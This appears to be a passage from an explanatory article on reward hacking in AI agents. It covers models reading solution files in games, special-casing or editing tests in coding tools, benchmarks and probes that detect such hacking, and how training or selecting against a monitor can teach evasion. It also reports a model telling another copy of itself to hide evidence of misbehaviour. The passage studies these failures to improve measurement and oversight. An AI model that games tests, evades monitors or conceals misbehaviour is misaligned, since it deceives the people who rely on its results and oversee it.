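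The paper argues that most of the hacking is deliberate. In some reasoning traces, models state the rules before breaking them, and in ten-round sequences of Wordle, a model that had used the solution file once almost always used it again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a model that believed it was allowed to read the file would also keep reading it. The experiments that varied the instructions are more convincing. All five models tested hacked less when the instructions explicitly forbade it, but some hacking remained even though those instructions were unambiguous.

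Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even hacked less. Making the game harder had a clearer effect. Most models hacked more often when they had fewer guesses in Wordle, for example, or more disks in Tower of Hanoi.

They measure ability by the hack-free win rate, which is the share of games a model wins among those in which it did not hack. If a model hacks mainly in hard games, the remaining games are easier than average and the win rate overstates its ability. METR's estimate of 71 hours has the same weakness.

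Researchers can count known hacks by planting shortcuts in a controlled setting. This method misses agents that exploit unplanned bugs, so it needs an environment with few existing bugs. Roth and colleagues have not yet extended it to coding agents, whose environments often contain such bugs.

### How developers measure hacking

Developers have also reported reward hacking in their own models. According to Roth and colleagues, Anthropic did so in its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document describing its tests of the model. Instead of solving the general problem, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected values for particular test cases, or it changed the test files. This happened in coding tools that customers use, such as Claude Code.

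Anthropic measured hacking using classifiers, tests that the model had not seen, and problems that are impossible to solve honestly. Hidden tests can catch code written for particular cases, while a classifier can also flag a model that changes the test files. Outsiders cannot check the classifiers because Anthropic has not released them.

The public benchmark ImpossibleBench changes the tests in ordinary coding problems so that no correct solution can pass. An agent that passes must have hacked, for example by writing special answers for the faulty tests, so no judge is needed to recognise a successful hack. An honest agent reports that the tests are wrong. The model Qwen3.5-27B hacked successfully in 42 of the 103 records that Meek and colleagues studied.

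A model that hacks on 41% of impossible problems may hack less often in ordinary work, where it can often succeed honestly. Rates from different sources are also hard to compare. Roth and colleagues cite a 2025 METR report that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while their own average for o3 is 16%. The tasks, opportunities to hack and detection methods all differ, so the lower figure does not show that o3 became more honest. To find out whether a new model hacks less than an older one, a developer needs to run both on the same tasks with the same detector.

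Besides tests and judges, engineers can use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of hacking. Meek and colleagues did this with a small number of labelled examples.

### When a monitor becomes a proxy

Once a monitor can detect hacking, it is tempting to train the agent not to trigger it. The training reward might then be

reward = test score − λ × flag,

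where flag is 1 if the monitor reports hacking and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. An agent can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in a way that the monitor misses. Both earn the same reward if the test score is the same, so the formula gives no reason to prefer honesty.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor flags 80 of them. After training with the penalty, the monitor flags only five cheating runs and misses another 60. Flagged runs have fallen by 94% but actual cheating has fallen by only 35%, so the number of flags now greatly overstates the improvement.

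Replacing or retraining the monitor does not necessarily solve this. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. An evaluator also gives the same score to many kinds of behaviour, perhaps including a valid proof and an invented one, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Meek and colleagues warn that models can also learn to disguise their internal activations, although they did not train their model against their probes.

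If developers keep the monitor out of training, they can use it to find a bug in a test environment, fix the bug and train again without rewarding the agent for avoiding the monitor. A fall in flagged runs is then better evidence that the agent cheats less.

METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. It also finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. That inference is limited, since a model may have more reason to hide some behaviours than others. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

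METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It believes ordinary pre-release testing cannot determine whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

Even when a monitor is not part of the reward, a developer can still select for agents that evade it. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may be the most honest or the best at evading the monitor. This selection is much weaker than training against the monitor, because the developer chooses among 20 versions instead of rewarding the agent over thousands of updates. But the effect grows if the developer keeps changing the training until the monitor stops flagging problems.

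One safeguard is to have people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag, without using the results to train the system or choose between versions. In the invented example, 60 of the 995 unflagged runs after training contain cheating. Careful readers would find about 18 of these in a sample of 300, even though cheating had almost disappeared according to the monitor.
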